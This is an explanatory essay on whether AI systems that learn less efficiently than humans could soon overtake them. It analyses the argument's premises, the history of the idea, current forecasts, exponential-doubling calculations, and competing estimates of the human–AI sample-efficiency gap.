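# Whether an AI that learns more slowly than humans could quickly overtake them

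## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need far more data than people do to learn most things. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have needed thousands of times as much driving data for their self-driving cars. Some people find this reassuring, since a machine that learns so slowly seems unlikely to outdo humans in general any time soon.

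The slow-learner argument starts from the fact that a rate of learning can grow, and that repeated doubling closes large gaps quickly. A system that learns at one thousandth of the human rate catches up with people after ten doublings, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. After one more doubling, it learns about twice as fast as people do. On this view, the slowness of present systems matters less than how often their learning rate doubles and whether it keeps doubling.

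### The premises

People usually put the argument in a sentence or two and skip most of its steps. In full it needs four premises.

Premise 1: AI systems learn at some fraction of the human rate.

Premise 2: That fraction grows by a steady factor in each period, for example by doubling every year.

Premise 3: Nothing stops the growth before the AI learns as fast as a human.

Premise 4: Faster learning becomes greater capability.

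Conclusion: AI systems will overtake humans, and soon.

Most people in the debate accept Premise 1, though they disagree a great deal about how small the fraction is and how much of it comes from unfair comparison. Premise 2 is more demanding than it looks because it assumes constant returns, meaning that each doubling of the learning rate takes as long as the one before. Researchers may well find the easy improvements first, in which case the tenth doubling could take far longer than the first. But if AI systems help to build better AI systems, later doublings may come faster.

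Premise 3 rules out a bottleneck, which is an input (data, experiments, computing power) whose scarcity caps progress however good the other inputs are. This assumption is separate from constant returns, because a trend can hold steady for eight doublings and then stop when an input runs short.

Premise 4 links two events that people often confuse. Rate parity is the moment when the AI learns as fast as a human, and capability parity is the moment when it has learned as much in total as a human has. A student who starts to learn as fast as a classmate would normally reach capability parity later, because the student still has to make up for the years in which the classmate learned more. An AI can reach capability parity first, because a company can make up for slow learning by training it on far more data. Patel observes that no human lives long enough to take in what a model takes in during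 training, and that one expensive round of training then serves billions of sessions with users. In work where training data is plentiful, an AI may therefore pass people in capability while it still learns much more slowly than they do. An AI that has just reached rate parity may remain a beginner for some time in work where data is scarce.

None of the four premises justifies the word "soon", which depends on the doubling time, the time the learning rate takes to double. Ten doublings take a decade if the rate doubles every year, but a century if it doubles every decade. Somebody could therefore accept all four premises without expecting the conclusion to come true in their lifetime.

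### What counts as learning

In this discussion, "learning rate" means how much a system learns per unit of time or experience, compared with a human. Engineers use the same term for something different, a setting that controls the size of each adjustment in training a neural network. According to Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, for example, a human learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

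That figure makes sense only as a measure of experience. A computer gets through text far faster than a child hears speech, so a model can learn very little from each sentence and still finish training within months. How slowly AI learns therefore depends on whether learning is measured against time or experience, and anyone who quotes a learning rate has to state which. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a 2026 forum post whose title abbreviates "recursive self-improvement", describes likely near-future systems as fast reasoners and slow learners, because they produce text at 100 to 1,000 times human speed but acquire deep new skills only when their developers build the next model, which takes weeks to months.

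It also matters where the learning happens. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns in at least three ways.

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. For example, the model receives the opening words of a sentence from a web page and predicts the next word. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the correct word more likely.

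Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, making attempts that score well more likely. A developer might have the model attempt the same mathematics problem several hundred times, check the answers automatically, and adjust its parameters to favour the correct attempts. Patel describes this as a way of using computation to produce good data, but adds that the model must already have some chance of finding a correct solution, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

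In-context learning is learning from material in the model's current input, without any change to its stored parameters. If a user pastes in the rules of an invented card game and the model then plays a legal hand, it has learned the game in context. It will not know the game in a new conversation without the rules.

A language model can learn at very different speeds in training and from the material in its context. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports a common claim that language models learn efficiently from context, even though they need many examples to learn the same sort of thing in training. If the claim is right, no single number describes how fast a language model learns.

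Two measures of efficiency come up often. The first, sample efficiency, is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A person who works out the rule of a visual puzzle from two solved examples is more sample-efficient at that puzzle than a program that needs ten thousand. *35 Thoughts* warns that the phrase is "probably a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities". That seems fair, since its human examples include learning to drive, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem, and it is not obvious that one skill underlies them all.

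Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. As an example, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed in pretraining to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.)

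Writers often treat sample efficiency and compute efficiency as interchangeable, which can seriously weaken the argument. A developer who runs a model over the same text four times gets more out of the data, which raises sample efficiency, but uses more computation. Conversely, a faster way of processing each word saves computation without reducing the number of words the model needs. A threefold yearly gain in compute efficiency is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a threefold yearly gain in the learning rate.

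### Earlier versions

The idea of building a machine that learns goes back to Alan Turing. In 1950 he estimated that sixty people, working at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years to write an intelligent program directly. He suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, notes that Turing assumed this "child machine" would take about as much teaching as a human child, and puts that at less than 1 per cent of the labour of direct programming. Turing's machine therefore starts at rate parity, whereas the slow-learner argument supposes a child machine that needs thousands of times as much schooling.

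Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, which The Decoder reprints as *The coming technological singularity*, is about the "singularity", the point beyond which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. Vinge allows that weak hardware might support a human-equivalent mind if its builders would accept one that was "literally slow", though he calls this far-fetched. Such a mind would be slow because of its hardware, so faster chips would speed it up. He does not discuss a mind that runs fast but learns little from each example.

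John Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, estimated how much an AI could gain from faster hardware alone. He imagined a human-level AI whose software is never improved. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend of falling computing costs, the speed available at a given price would double every year, so after ten years a machine of the same price could run that software 1,000 times faster. By Hall's figures, it could then take a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output, including all the learning involved, in a couple of weeks. He also says it could read an average book in one second. At 1,000 times human speed, a book that takes a person five or six hours would actually take about twenty seconds, but this error doesn't affect his general point.

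The calculation multiplies learning per hour but doesn't change sample efficiency. A mind that needs a thousand lessons to learn a skill still needs a thousand, and gets through them sooner only if somebody can supply them sooner. Hall could ignore this because the AI in his example already learned as well as a person.

Even so, Hall expected a slower takeoff than others feared. Takeoff is the rapid rise of AI from about human level to far beyond it. One reason was hardware. He estimated that only the world's top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that even one of those would only approximate a normal human mind. Another reason came from his analysis of self-improvement. For half a century, programs that learned to improve themselves, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, had stalled at some disappointing level, and many researchers had concluded that unlimited self-improvement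 was a "bootstrap fallacy". One argument Hall considers for that conclusion concerns the learning rate. Every learner needs a bias towards some explanations over others. A stronger bias speeds up learning, but it also narrows what the system can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck. If this trade-off holds generally, the learning rate cannot keep doubling without narrowing the range of things the system can learn.

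Hall thought the scientific community showed how learners could escape a wrong bias. An individual scientist can keep one for a whole career, while a community tries many biases and eventually finds one that fits. He concluded that unlimited learning is possible but takes a community of minds at the level of research scientists, and that "any takeoff will happen more slowly" as a result. People need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert, and communities need still more time to work out a theory and put it into practice. In support, he predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but language models could program early on and driving remains hard to automate. His point about communities does not depend on that forecast, though developers can now run thousands of copies of a model at once, which makes a community much easier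 to assemble than it was in 2007.

In a later essay, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall distinguishes an individual's ability, which stays fairly stable through life, from the scientific community's knowledge, which keeps growing. AI would speed up that growth. On a graph of human knowledge over time, he writes, "you just change the dates on the x-axis". In this picture, the learning rate is much higher, but what can ultimately be learned stays the same.

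Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2017), a post on a popular technology blog, is an early explicit statement of the slow-learner argument. It reports that a system from the AI company DeepMind learned ten times faster than before and was still slower than humans but edging towards their speed. It then cites the "Law of Accelerating Returns", the idea that technological progress is exponential, and suggests that such systems might soon catch up with people and overtake them. The evidence is thin, because a single tenfold gain gives neither a doubling time nor any reason to think that the next tenfold gain will come as easily.

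### Where people stand now

Most of the more careful recent writers do not defend the steady factor in Premise 2. Those who expect AI to overtake people quickly tend to expect its learning rate to lag for a while and then improve rapidly.

In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson expects AI systems to match human researchers at AI research while they still have weak sample efficiency, because they will be faster, more numerous and better read. He then expects them to improve their sample efficiency by designing better learning algorithms during a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI software drive accelerating progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Davidson's milestone of "AI-human parity" is the point at which a company would get about as much research done with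 only its AIs as with only its human staff. Rate parity is a separate milestone, which he expects to come later.

In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, the same sequence happens within a single year. Its AIs start 2027 about as data-inefficient as the systems of 2025, but they still speed up AI research and reach superhuman data efficiency by December. The scenario measures the remaining gap in compute efficiency because its authors struggled to find a good definition of data efficiency.

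Both stories reverse Premise 4, with capability in one field, AI research, coming first and producing the faster learning. They then depend on whether a poor learner can do the research that would make it a good one. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* doubts this. It suggests that "slow-learning AGIs" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do about any intellectual work a person can) may arrive between 2028 and 2032 without being much quicker than humanity at inventing a better way to learn. On that path, nothing substantially new might appear until 2040 to 2050, when robot-built industry has multiplied the supply of computing power. The author still gives a 50 per cent chance of takeoff by 2032, so the long delay is an upper range and not a central forecast.

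Patel doubts that the trend exists. He finds it unclear that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly widened and improved the data. By contrast, *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows AI agents through day-long tasks with feedback, finds that their learning speed has improved rapidly across recent generations of models. Both can be right, because Patel is talking about how much data it takes to train a model, while *EdgeBench* measures how quickly a finished agent improves as it works.

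Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, grants that data efficiency has improved over the past decade but argues that progress is far too slow to close the gap in the next decade. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that current algorithms lack something fundamental but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about risk. Byrnes reasons that if the brain manages with so little, much better algorithms must remain undiscovered, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system. Discovering such an algorithm would cause a sudden jump that a trend line fitted to earlier progress would not predict.

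The forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes Premise 1, arguing that most of the apparent gap disappears on closer inspection. Some of it comes from unfair comparisons, such as comparing a teenager's driving lessons with the whole training of a network that began with no knowledge of the world, when the teenager also has nearly two decades of experience seeing and moving. Limits on hardware and data also push developers towards small models trained on enormous amounts of text. The post's other two causes are the assumptions that evolution built into people and the internal model of the world that the brain apparently uses in trial-and-error learning, which developers have not yet copied in language models. Byrnes replied that the complaint about driving lessons misses his point, because no known general-purpose algorithm could spend eighteen years roaming virtual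 worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. If the gap is smaller than it looks, the AI has fewer doublings to go, but some of the progress that people count as faster learning may only be a better head start.

### What a judge of the argument has to find out

The disagreements come down to six questions, and it helps to take them in this order.

1. For a given starting fraction and doubling time, when does the AI reach rate parity, and how much later does it reach capability parity?
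2. How far behind humans do AI systems learn now, once the comparison is fair?
3. How fast is the gap closing, and does the evidence show better learning or only better data and more computation?
4. What could go on multiplying the learning rate, and how large a gain could each source supply?
5. Does each doubling stay as easy as the last, or do the gains get harder or easier to find?
6. Will a shortage of data, experiments or computing power stop the growth before parity?

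## Calculating when a slow learner overtakes

The date when an AI learns as fast as a human (rate parity) depends only on how much slower it initially learns and how long its learning rate takes to double. The date when it becomes as capable as the human (capability parity) also depends on how much the human already knows.

The calculations here use illustrative gaps of a hundredfold and a millionfold, and illustrative doubling times of three months and one year. *EdgeBench* reports a doubling time of roughly three months for agents' learning speed. The millionfold gap comes from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) before adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. The hundredfold gap and the one-year doubling time are round numbers chosen for contrast.

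### Rate parity

Let r₀ be the AI's learning rate at the start, as a fraction of the human rate, which counts as 1. Let d be the doubling time. After one doubling time the AI's rate is 2r₀, after two it is 4r₀, and after any time t it is

r(t) = r₀ × 2^(t/d)

The AI reaches rate parity when r(t) equals 1, which happens when 2^(t/d) equals 1/r₀. Call 1/r₀ the gap, G, so that an AI learning at one hundredth of the human rate has a gap of 100. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

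time to rate parity = d × log₂ G

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number. The formula therefore multiplies the number of doublings by the time each one takes.

An AI that learns 100 times more slowly than humans must double its learning rate 6.6 times to match theirs. That takes 20 months if the rate doubles every three months, and 6.6 years if it doubles every year. An AI that learns a million times more slowly needs 19.9 doublings, which take about 5 years with a three-month doubling time and about 20 years with a one-year doubling time.

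The formula can also be used backwards to check forecasts. To close a millionfold gap within four years, the learning rate would have to double about every 2.4 months. In November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AIs would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. His forecast doesn't require a doubling every 2.4 months, because he doesn't assume steady growth. He expects automated AI research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. AIs can also match human experts before they learn as fast as humans do.

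### Why the doubling time matters more than the gap

The time to rate parity is proportional to the doubling time, but it grows only with the logarithm of the gap. Doubling any gap adds one doubling time, and making it ten times larger adds 3.3 doubling times. A millionfold gap therefore takes only three times as long to close as a hundredfold one. Squaring the gap delays parity as much as doubling the doubling time does.

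The gap is hard to estimate, but the uncertainty has a limited effect on the time needed to close it. On Patel's figures, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has a 50,000-fold gap, which takes 15.6 doublings to close, and a model trained on 200 trillion has a million-fold gap, which takes 19.9. With a three-month doubling time, this twentyfold difference adds about thirteen months.

Much smaller disagreements about the doubling time have a similar effect. *EdgeBench* found that learning speed rose eightfold over 221 days, which is three doublings of 74 days each, while the trend line through all the leading models gives a doubling time of about three months. For a millionfold gap, these two estimates from the same data put rate parity roughly a year apart.

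Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report is a good real-world example. It forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computation was needed to train it and how quickly that computation was becoming available. Cotra combined several guesses at the requirement, some of them odd, such as the total computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. Critics attacked these guesses, but according to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the model's estimates. The gap between the required and available computation was about twelve orders of magnitude, so even large differences between the guesses had little effect on the forecast.

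The forecasts went wrong on the growth rate. Cotra, and Davidson in his 2023 update of the model, expected effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Later data put the figure at 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms had improved threefold a year instead of the assumed 30 per cent or so. By simple division, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at the slower rate and 11.7 years at the faster one, whereas a tenfold error in the requirement would have changed the result by less than two years at either rate. When John Crox put the later growth figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

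Effective compute and learning rate are different quantities, but the same arithmetic applies to both, and so does the same criticism. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra's model used fixed values for its core variables rather than ranges. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026. Someone who is unsure whether the doubling time is three months or a year should be unsure by a factor of four about the time until rate parity, even if they measure the current gap precisely.

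### Capability parity

To find out when the AI catches up in total, one has to add up everything it has learned.

Measure learning in human-years, where one human-year is what a person learns in a year. The AI's total by time t is the area under its rate curve from 0 to t, which is the integral of r₀ × 2^(s/d) over that period:

L(t) = r₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and it appears because integrating 2^(s/d) divides it by (ln 2)/d. Apart from a small correction for the start, the total learned equals the AI's current rate multiplied by d/ln 2, which is about 1.44 doubling times. So an exponentially improving learner could learn as much again as it has learned so far within about 1.44 doubling times, even if it stopped improving today.

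Suppose the human has a head start of 20 years and goes on learning at the normal rate. The human's total is then 20 + t, and capability parity comes when

r₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1) = 20 + t

The unknown t appears both in the exponent and outside it, so the equation is easiest to solve by trial. With a hundredfold gap and a three-month doubling time, the AI has learned 14.8 human-years and the human 23 after 3 years. After 3.25 years, the AI has learned 29.5 and the human 23.25. So the AI overtakes the human after about 3.2 years. With a one-year doubling time, it takes 11.1 years.

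| Gap | Doubling time | Rate parity | Capability parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 months | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 6.6 years | 11.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3 months | 5.0 years | 6.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 year | 19.9 years | 24.9 years |

In the fastest case, the AI has accumulated only 0.36 human-years of learning when it reaches rate parity, about what a person learns in four months, while the human has accumulated 21.7. The AI therefore does almost all of its catching up in the next eighteen months, as its rate climbs from the human level to about 64 times that. A year before capability parity, its total is still less than 1.5 human-years.

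The wait between rate parity and capability parity depends very little on how far behind the AI's learning rate started. After rate parity, the AI's total learning doubles about as often as its rate does, and it needs six doublings to get from 0.36 human-years to about 23, whether its rate started a hundred or a million times behind. For the same reason, giving the human a head start of 40 years instead of 20 delays capability parity by less than three months in the fastest case.

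The constant d/ln 2 also appears in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), a light-hearted paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues about whether someone with a long calculation to run should buy a computer now or wait for a faster one. If computing power doubles every 18 months, waiting gives an earlier finish for any calculation that would take a current machine more than 26 months, which is 18/ln 2. For a 40-month calculation, the buyer can wait two years, buy a new computer, compute for a bit over a year and finish at about the same time as somebody who started at once. The human in the slow-learner argument is like the person who started at once and kept going at the same speed. With a three-month doubling time, the threshold falls to 4.3 months, so a learning task that would take the present AI longer than that would finish sooner if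 its developer waited for a better learner.

The first formula works with a learning rate per unit of time or per unit of experience. The second adds up learning over calendar time, so it needs a rate per unit of time, but Patel's millionfold gap is per token. A model that learns a millionth as much from each token as a person does, but reads a million times as many tokens a day, learns as much per day as the person. The table's capability figures for the millionfold gap therefore apply only to an AI that gets its experience no faster than people do, such as one that has to learn a job from events that unfold at their own pace.

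### How little warning there is

The AI learns at half the human rate one doubling before rate parity, and at a quarter of it two doublings before. At a time x before parity, its rate is 2^(−x/d) of the human rate, where d is the doubling time. With a hundredfold gap and a three-month doubling time, the AI is halfway to parity after ten months and learns at a tenth of the human rate. With a millionfold gap, it learns at a thousandth of the human rate when it is halfway to parity.

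The environmental writer Donella Meadows tells an old French riddle about exponential growth. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. On day 20 it covers about a thousandth of the pond, too little to worry most owners. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29, one day before it covers the whole pond.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil often uses the Human Genome Project to make the same point. Fortune reports him saying that the fifteen-year project was only 1 per cent done after seven years and that critics called it impossible, but that seven yearly doublings from 1 per cent were enough to finish it on schedule. His example almost exactly matches the case of a hundredfold gap with a one-year doubling time.

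The pond owner knows in advance that the lily will keep doubling, and Kurzweil tells his story knowing that the project succeeded. At the time, a project that is 1 per cent done after seven years looks the same whether it is about to take off or stall. The riddle is a real objection to people who are reassured by how slowly AI learns today, because it shows that a low level is poor evidence of safety when growth is steady. But it doesn't help determine whether the growth is steady.

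The amount of warning depends on the doubling time, not on the original gap. If people start paying attention when the AI learns at a tenth of the human rate, 3.3 doublings remain before it learns as fast as humans. That takes ten months in the fast case and more than three years in the slow one. Three years is enough time to pass a law or retrain for another job, but ten months often isn't.

Tracking the AI's learning rate would give observers eighteen months' notice of capability parity. They could miss this warning if they tracked only what the AI had learned in total, because that would still be less than 2 per cent of the human level on the day of rate parity, at least in the fast hundredfold case.

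### An AI that already knows a lot

So far the AI has started with nothing, which is plainly false of a model that has read much of the internet. To correct for this, add a starting stock of knowledge, K, to the AI's side of the equation:

K + r₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1) = 20 + t

Starting with a moderate stock of knowledge makes little difference. With a hundredfold gap and a three-month doubling time, an AI that starts with 10 human-years of knowledge reaches capability parity after 2.95 years instead of 3.16, which saves two and a half months. Starting with 19 human-years saves only about eight months. The AI learns so fast late in the process that it would have gained those years of knowledge quickly anyway.

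If the AI's initial stock exactly matches the person's head start of 20 human-years, the two are level on the first day. The AI then falls behind because it learns more slowly for the next 20 months. The person's lead peaks at 1.3 human-years, when the two learning rates become equal, and the AI overtakes the person after about 2.3 years. An AI that starts with more than 21.3 human-years stays ahead in capability throughout, even though it initially learns at one hundredth of the human rate.

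Which of these cases applies depends on whether the stock covers the work. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas an AI needs something like that even after pretraining. In a field that is new to everyone, neither the person nor the AI has a stock or a head start, so K and the 20 both drop out of the equation. The person then leads for 2.3 years if the doubling time is three months and for 9.3 years if it is one year. The same learning rate can therefore give quite different dates for familiar office work and for an entirely new field.

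### What the sums assume

The gap between human and AI learning depends heavily on the test, although the formulas assume a single gap. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that the newest models learn nearly as much from practice as people do on a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, in which models play a board game ten times. A gap of nearly 1 needs almost no doublings to close, while Patel's gap needs twenty. If there are many kinds of sample efficiency, as *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests, then each skill has its own gap and perhaps its own doubling time. An average date could then be wrong for every skill, since an AI could reach rate parity at one skill this year and at another in the 2040s.

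The formulas also hold the doubling time fixed, but over twenty doublings even a gradual change in it would shift the dates considerably.

These estimates also depend on the AI's learning rate having no ceiling below the human rate or just above it. A ceiling below the human rate rules out rate parity. A ceiling slightly above it doesn't change the date of rate parity but greatly delays capability parity, because in the fast case the AI eventually learns 64 times as fast as a person. If the AI's rate stops growing at twice the human rate, capability parity takes 23 years instead of 3.2, and if it stops at ten times the human rate, 4.6 years. If it stops at exactly the human rate, an AI that started with nothing stays about 21 human-years behind permanently. Good evidence that AI will soon learn as fast as people is therefore not enough to show that it will soon know as much.

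A past trend doesn't show whether progress has a ceiling. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation that poses the same puzzle about waiting for a faster machine, notes that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. A measure can also have a ceiling. *EdgeBench* scores run from 0 to 100, and the best model averaged 39 after two hours on the full set of tasks, so its average can double only once. The measured trend would then flatten even if the agents' ability to learn kept improving.

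The last assumption is that learned quantities add up, so that two years of learning are worth twice as much as one. *EdgeBench* gives some reason for doubt. Averaged over 134 tasks, an agent's best score after working for a time t closely follows

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the highest score within reach, t_mid is the time the agent takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. The curve flattens as it nears S_max. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, so the last ten hours added much less than the first two. Test points are not units of knowledge, however, and the later points may simply be harder to earn. What human learners gain from practice often levels off too, which the formula ignores when it credits the person with one full human-year every year.

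Adding up also requires the AI to keep what it has learned while its learning ability improves. That often fails, because developers may train a new model from scratch instead of extending the old one. We can calculate the resulting loss with the method of Gottbrath and colleagues. If each new learner begins with nothing and keeps a fixed speed, the best plan is to start the final one d/ln 2 before the finish, or 4.3 months in the fast case. It then learns about 37 per cent of what a continuously improving learner would have accumulated by the same date. This delays capability parity only from 3.2 years to 3.5, because the total doubles every three months.

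The many parallel copies that Forethought expects could move the dates the other way. If a hundred copies each learn at one hundredth of the human rate and can pool what they learn without overlap, together they learn as fast as one person. Doubling the number of copies then has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. But if all hundred learn the same thing, the group knows no more than a single copy does.

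## Measuring how far AI learning lags behind human learning

Estimates of how much more slowly AI learns than humans do range from almost no difference to a factor of several million. The people who make these estimates mostly agree about the facts but compare different things. They may count words, hours of practice or computation, and they may consider a whole upbringing or a single skill.

### Counting words

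The largest estimates of the gap compare the text a language model trains on with the language a person hears and reads. Patel's figures in *The data black hole at the center of AI* imply that the model takes in 50,000 to a million times as much. This ratio depends on his assumption that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words by the age of eighteen, which Patel rounds to 200 million.

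The amount of language people encounter varies widely. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), by the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, put the upper bound for speech at about a million words a month, close to Patel's rate. With books added, a keen reader might have met 400 million words by the age of twenty. A child who hears little talk gets closer to 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by twenty, and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank found that the models of the time were trained on three to five orders of magnitude more language than people encounter.

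The ratio depends heavily on which person and model you compare. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens, about 1,250 times what the keen reader had encountered. A model that trains on 200 trillion tokens gets nearly seven million times as much language as the twenty-year-old at the bottom of Frank's range. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for young children and 1 to 10 trillion for many current models, which puts the ratio between 10,000 and a million.

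Lancaster University quotes a figure of 92,000 years for a human learning at ChatGPT's rate, which is probably the same word-count estimate expressed in time. A person who hears a million words a month would hear about 1.1 trillion in 92,000 years, roughly the amount of text used to train a large model from 2022.

All these ratios compare how much each learner took in, without adjusting for differences in skill. A leading model knows a great deal of chemistry, case law and computer code that no eighteen-year-old knows, and some of its trillions of training tokens covered those subjects. Dividing the model's total by the person's therefore overstates how much text a model needs to match a person. But models still fall short of children when trained on a similar number of words. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reports Frank's comment that toddlers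 start to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas the 2019 model GPT-2 becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million.

### Counting practice at one skill

Comparing a person and a machine on a single skill avoids some of this trouble, because one can at least check that they perform it equally well. But it is hard to decide how much of the person's earlier life to count.

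The teenager's 20 hours of driving practice follow sixteen years of everyday experience, or about 93,000 hours at sixteen waking hours a day. Counting childhood therefore multiplies the teenager's experience by nearly 5,000. Patel accepts that childhood may count but says the self-driving companies have still needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. That would be between 93 million and 930 million hours of driving.

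This seems right for Tesla but too high for Waymo. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which is about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves. At the same speed, that is about 7 million hours, or only about 70 times the teenager's waking life. These mileages are rough guides to the amount of training data, because the companies don't train their systems on every mile and also train them in simulation.

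Sceptics also cite AlphaStar, the system DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. One calculation uses 60,000 years of practice against itself for AlphaStar and 23 years of practice for a human professional, assuming the professional played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35. On these figures, the human learned more than 2,500 times faster. The human figure is deliberately far too high, but the figure for AlphaStar is more doubtful.

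*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives enough detail for a separate estimate. The system trained twelve agents side by side for 44 days. For each agent, a learning program processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, so 25,000 were new. A step covered about 0.37 seconds of play. Each agent therefore gained about 9,250 seconds of experience every second, or about 1,100 years over the 44 days. The total for all twelve was about 13,400 years. The paper also mentions 16,000 simultaneous matches per agent. If those ran at normal speed, the total would be about 23,000 years, well short of 60,000 years.

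Assuming 23 years of human practice, the gap is a factor of about 50 for a single agent and 580 for the whole group. Assuming 10,000 hours, which is probably nearer the truth, it is about 1,000 for one agent and 12,000 for the group. It isn't obvious whether it's fairer to count one agent's practice or the whole group's. The agents learned by playing one another, but professionals also learn from thousands of other players, and nobody adds those players' hours to the professionals' totals.

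An earlier version of the system needed far less practice. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that each agent had up to 200 years of play before the system beat a top professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil. That is about 175 times 10,000 hours. But this version had an easier job because it could see all its visible units without moving the camera and specialised in one of the game's three races on one map.

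Both versions of AlphaStar also began by imitating people. Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 recorded games of about ten minutes each, or eighteen years of play, and imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84 per cent of ranked players. Trial and error then took it above 99.8 per cent within 44 days. Thousands of games ran at once, so AlphaStar learned faster in calendar time than a professional does over a career.

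### Counting computation

Some researchers compare how much computation humans and AI systems use to learn. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say that language models learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans." They use Ajeya Cotra's estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ basic arithmetical operations while it learns over a lifetime. They then suppose that a future GPT-6 will train with about 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times as many, and ask what would follow if it were as capable as a human.

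The GPT-6 in this calculation is a projection from the growth of training runs, not one of the models OpenAI has since released under that name. A human-level model trained with 10²⁶ operations would lag behind human learning by a factor of only 100.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a Forethought paper, makes a similar estimate for the first AI systems able to fully automate AI research. Assuming they are trained with 10²⁸ operations, it puts them four orders of magnitude behind human learning. The paper calls this a "very toy calculation" and gives a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

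Both results use the same figure of 10²⁴ for the brain, so they aren't independent support for a gap of that general size. The tenfold difference between them comes entirely from a guess about the machine. Forethought also estimates the gap at a future date, when AI research has just become fully automatic, so its figure excludes any progress developers make before then.

The gap in computation comes out smaller than the gap in words because the brain does so much with each word. Dividing 10²⁴ operations by 200 million words gives 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per word. If Forethought's automated researcher trained on 100 trillion tokens, it would spend 10¹⁴ operations on each, fifty times fewer. Its gap in words would be 500,000 and its gap in computation 10,000. (This charges all the brain's work to language, although most of it goes on other things.)

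People may even be wasteful with computation when they learn. The Forethought paper notes that a brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in thirty years, counting one per second. By the rules developers use for language models, that is far too little data for so large a network. An AI could therefore learn with as little computation as people use long before it could learn from as few examples.

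### Whether evolution did the pretraining

Many people object to all these comparisons because humans don't start from nothing. They argue that evolution did our pretraining over billions of years, so counting only what a person experiences in one lifetime is unfair.

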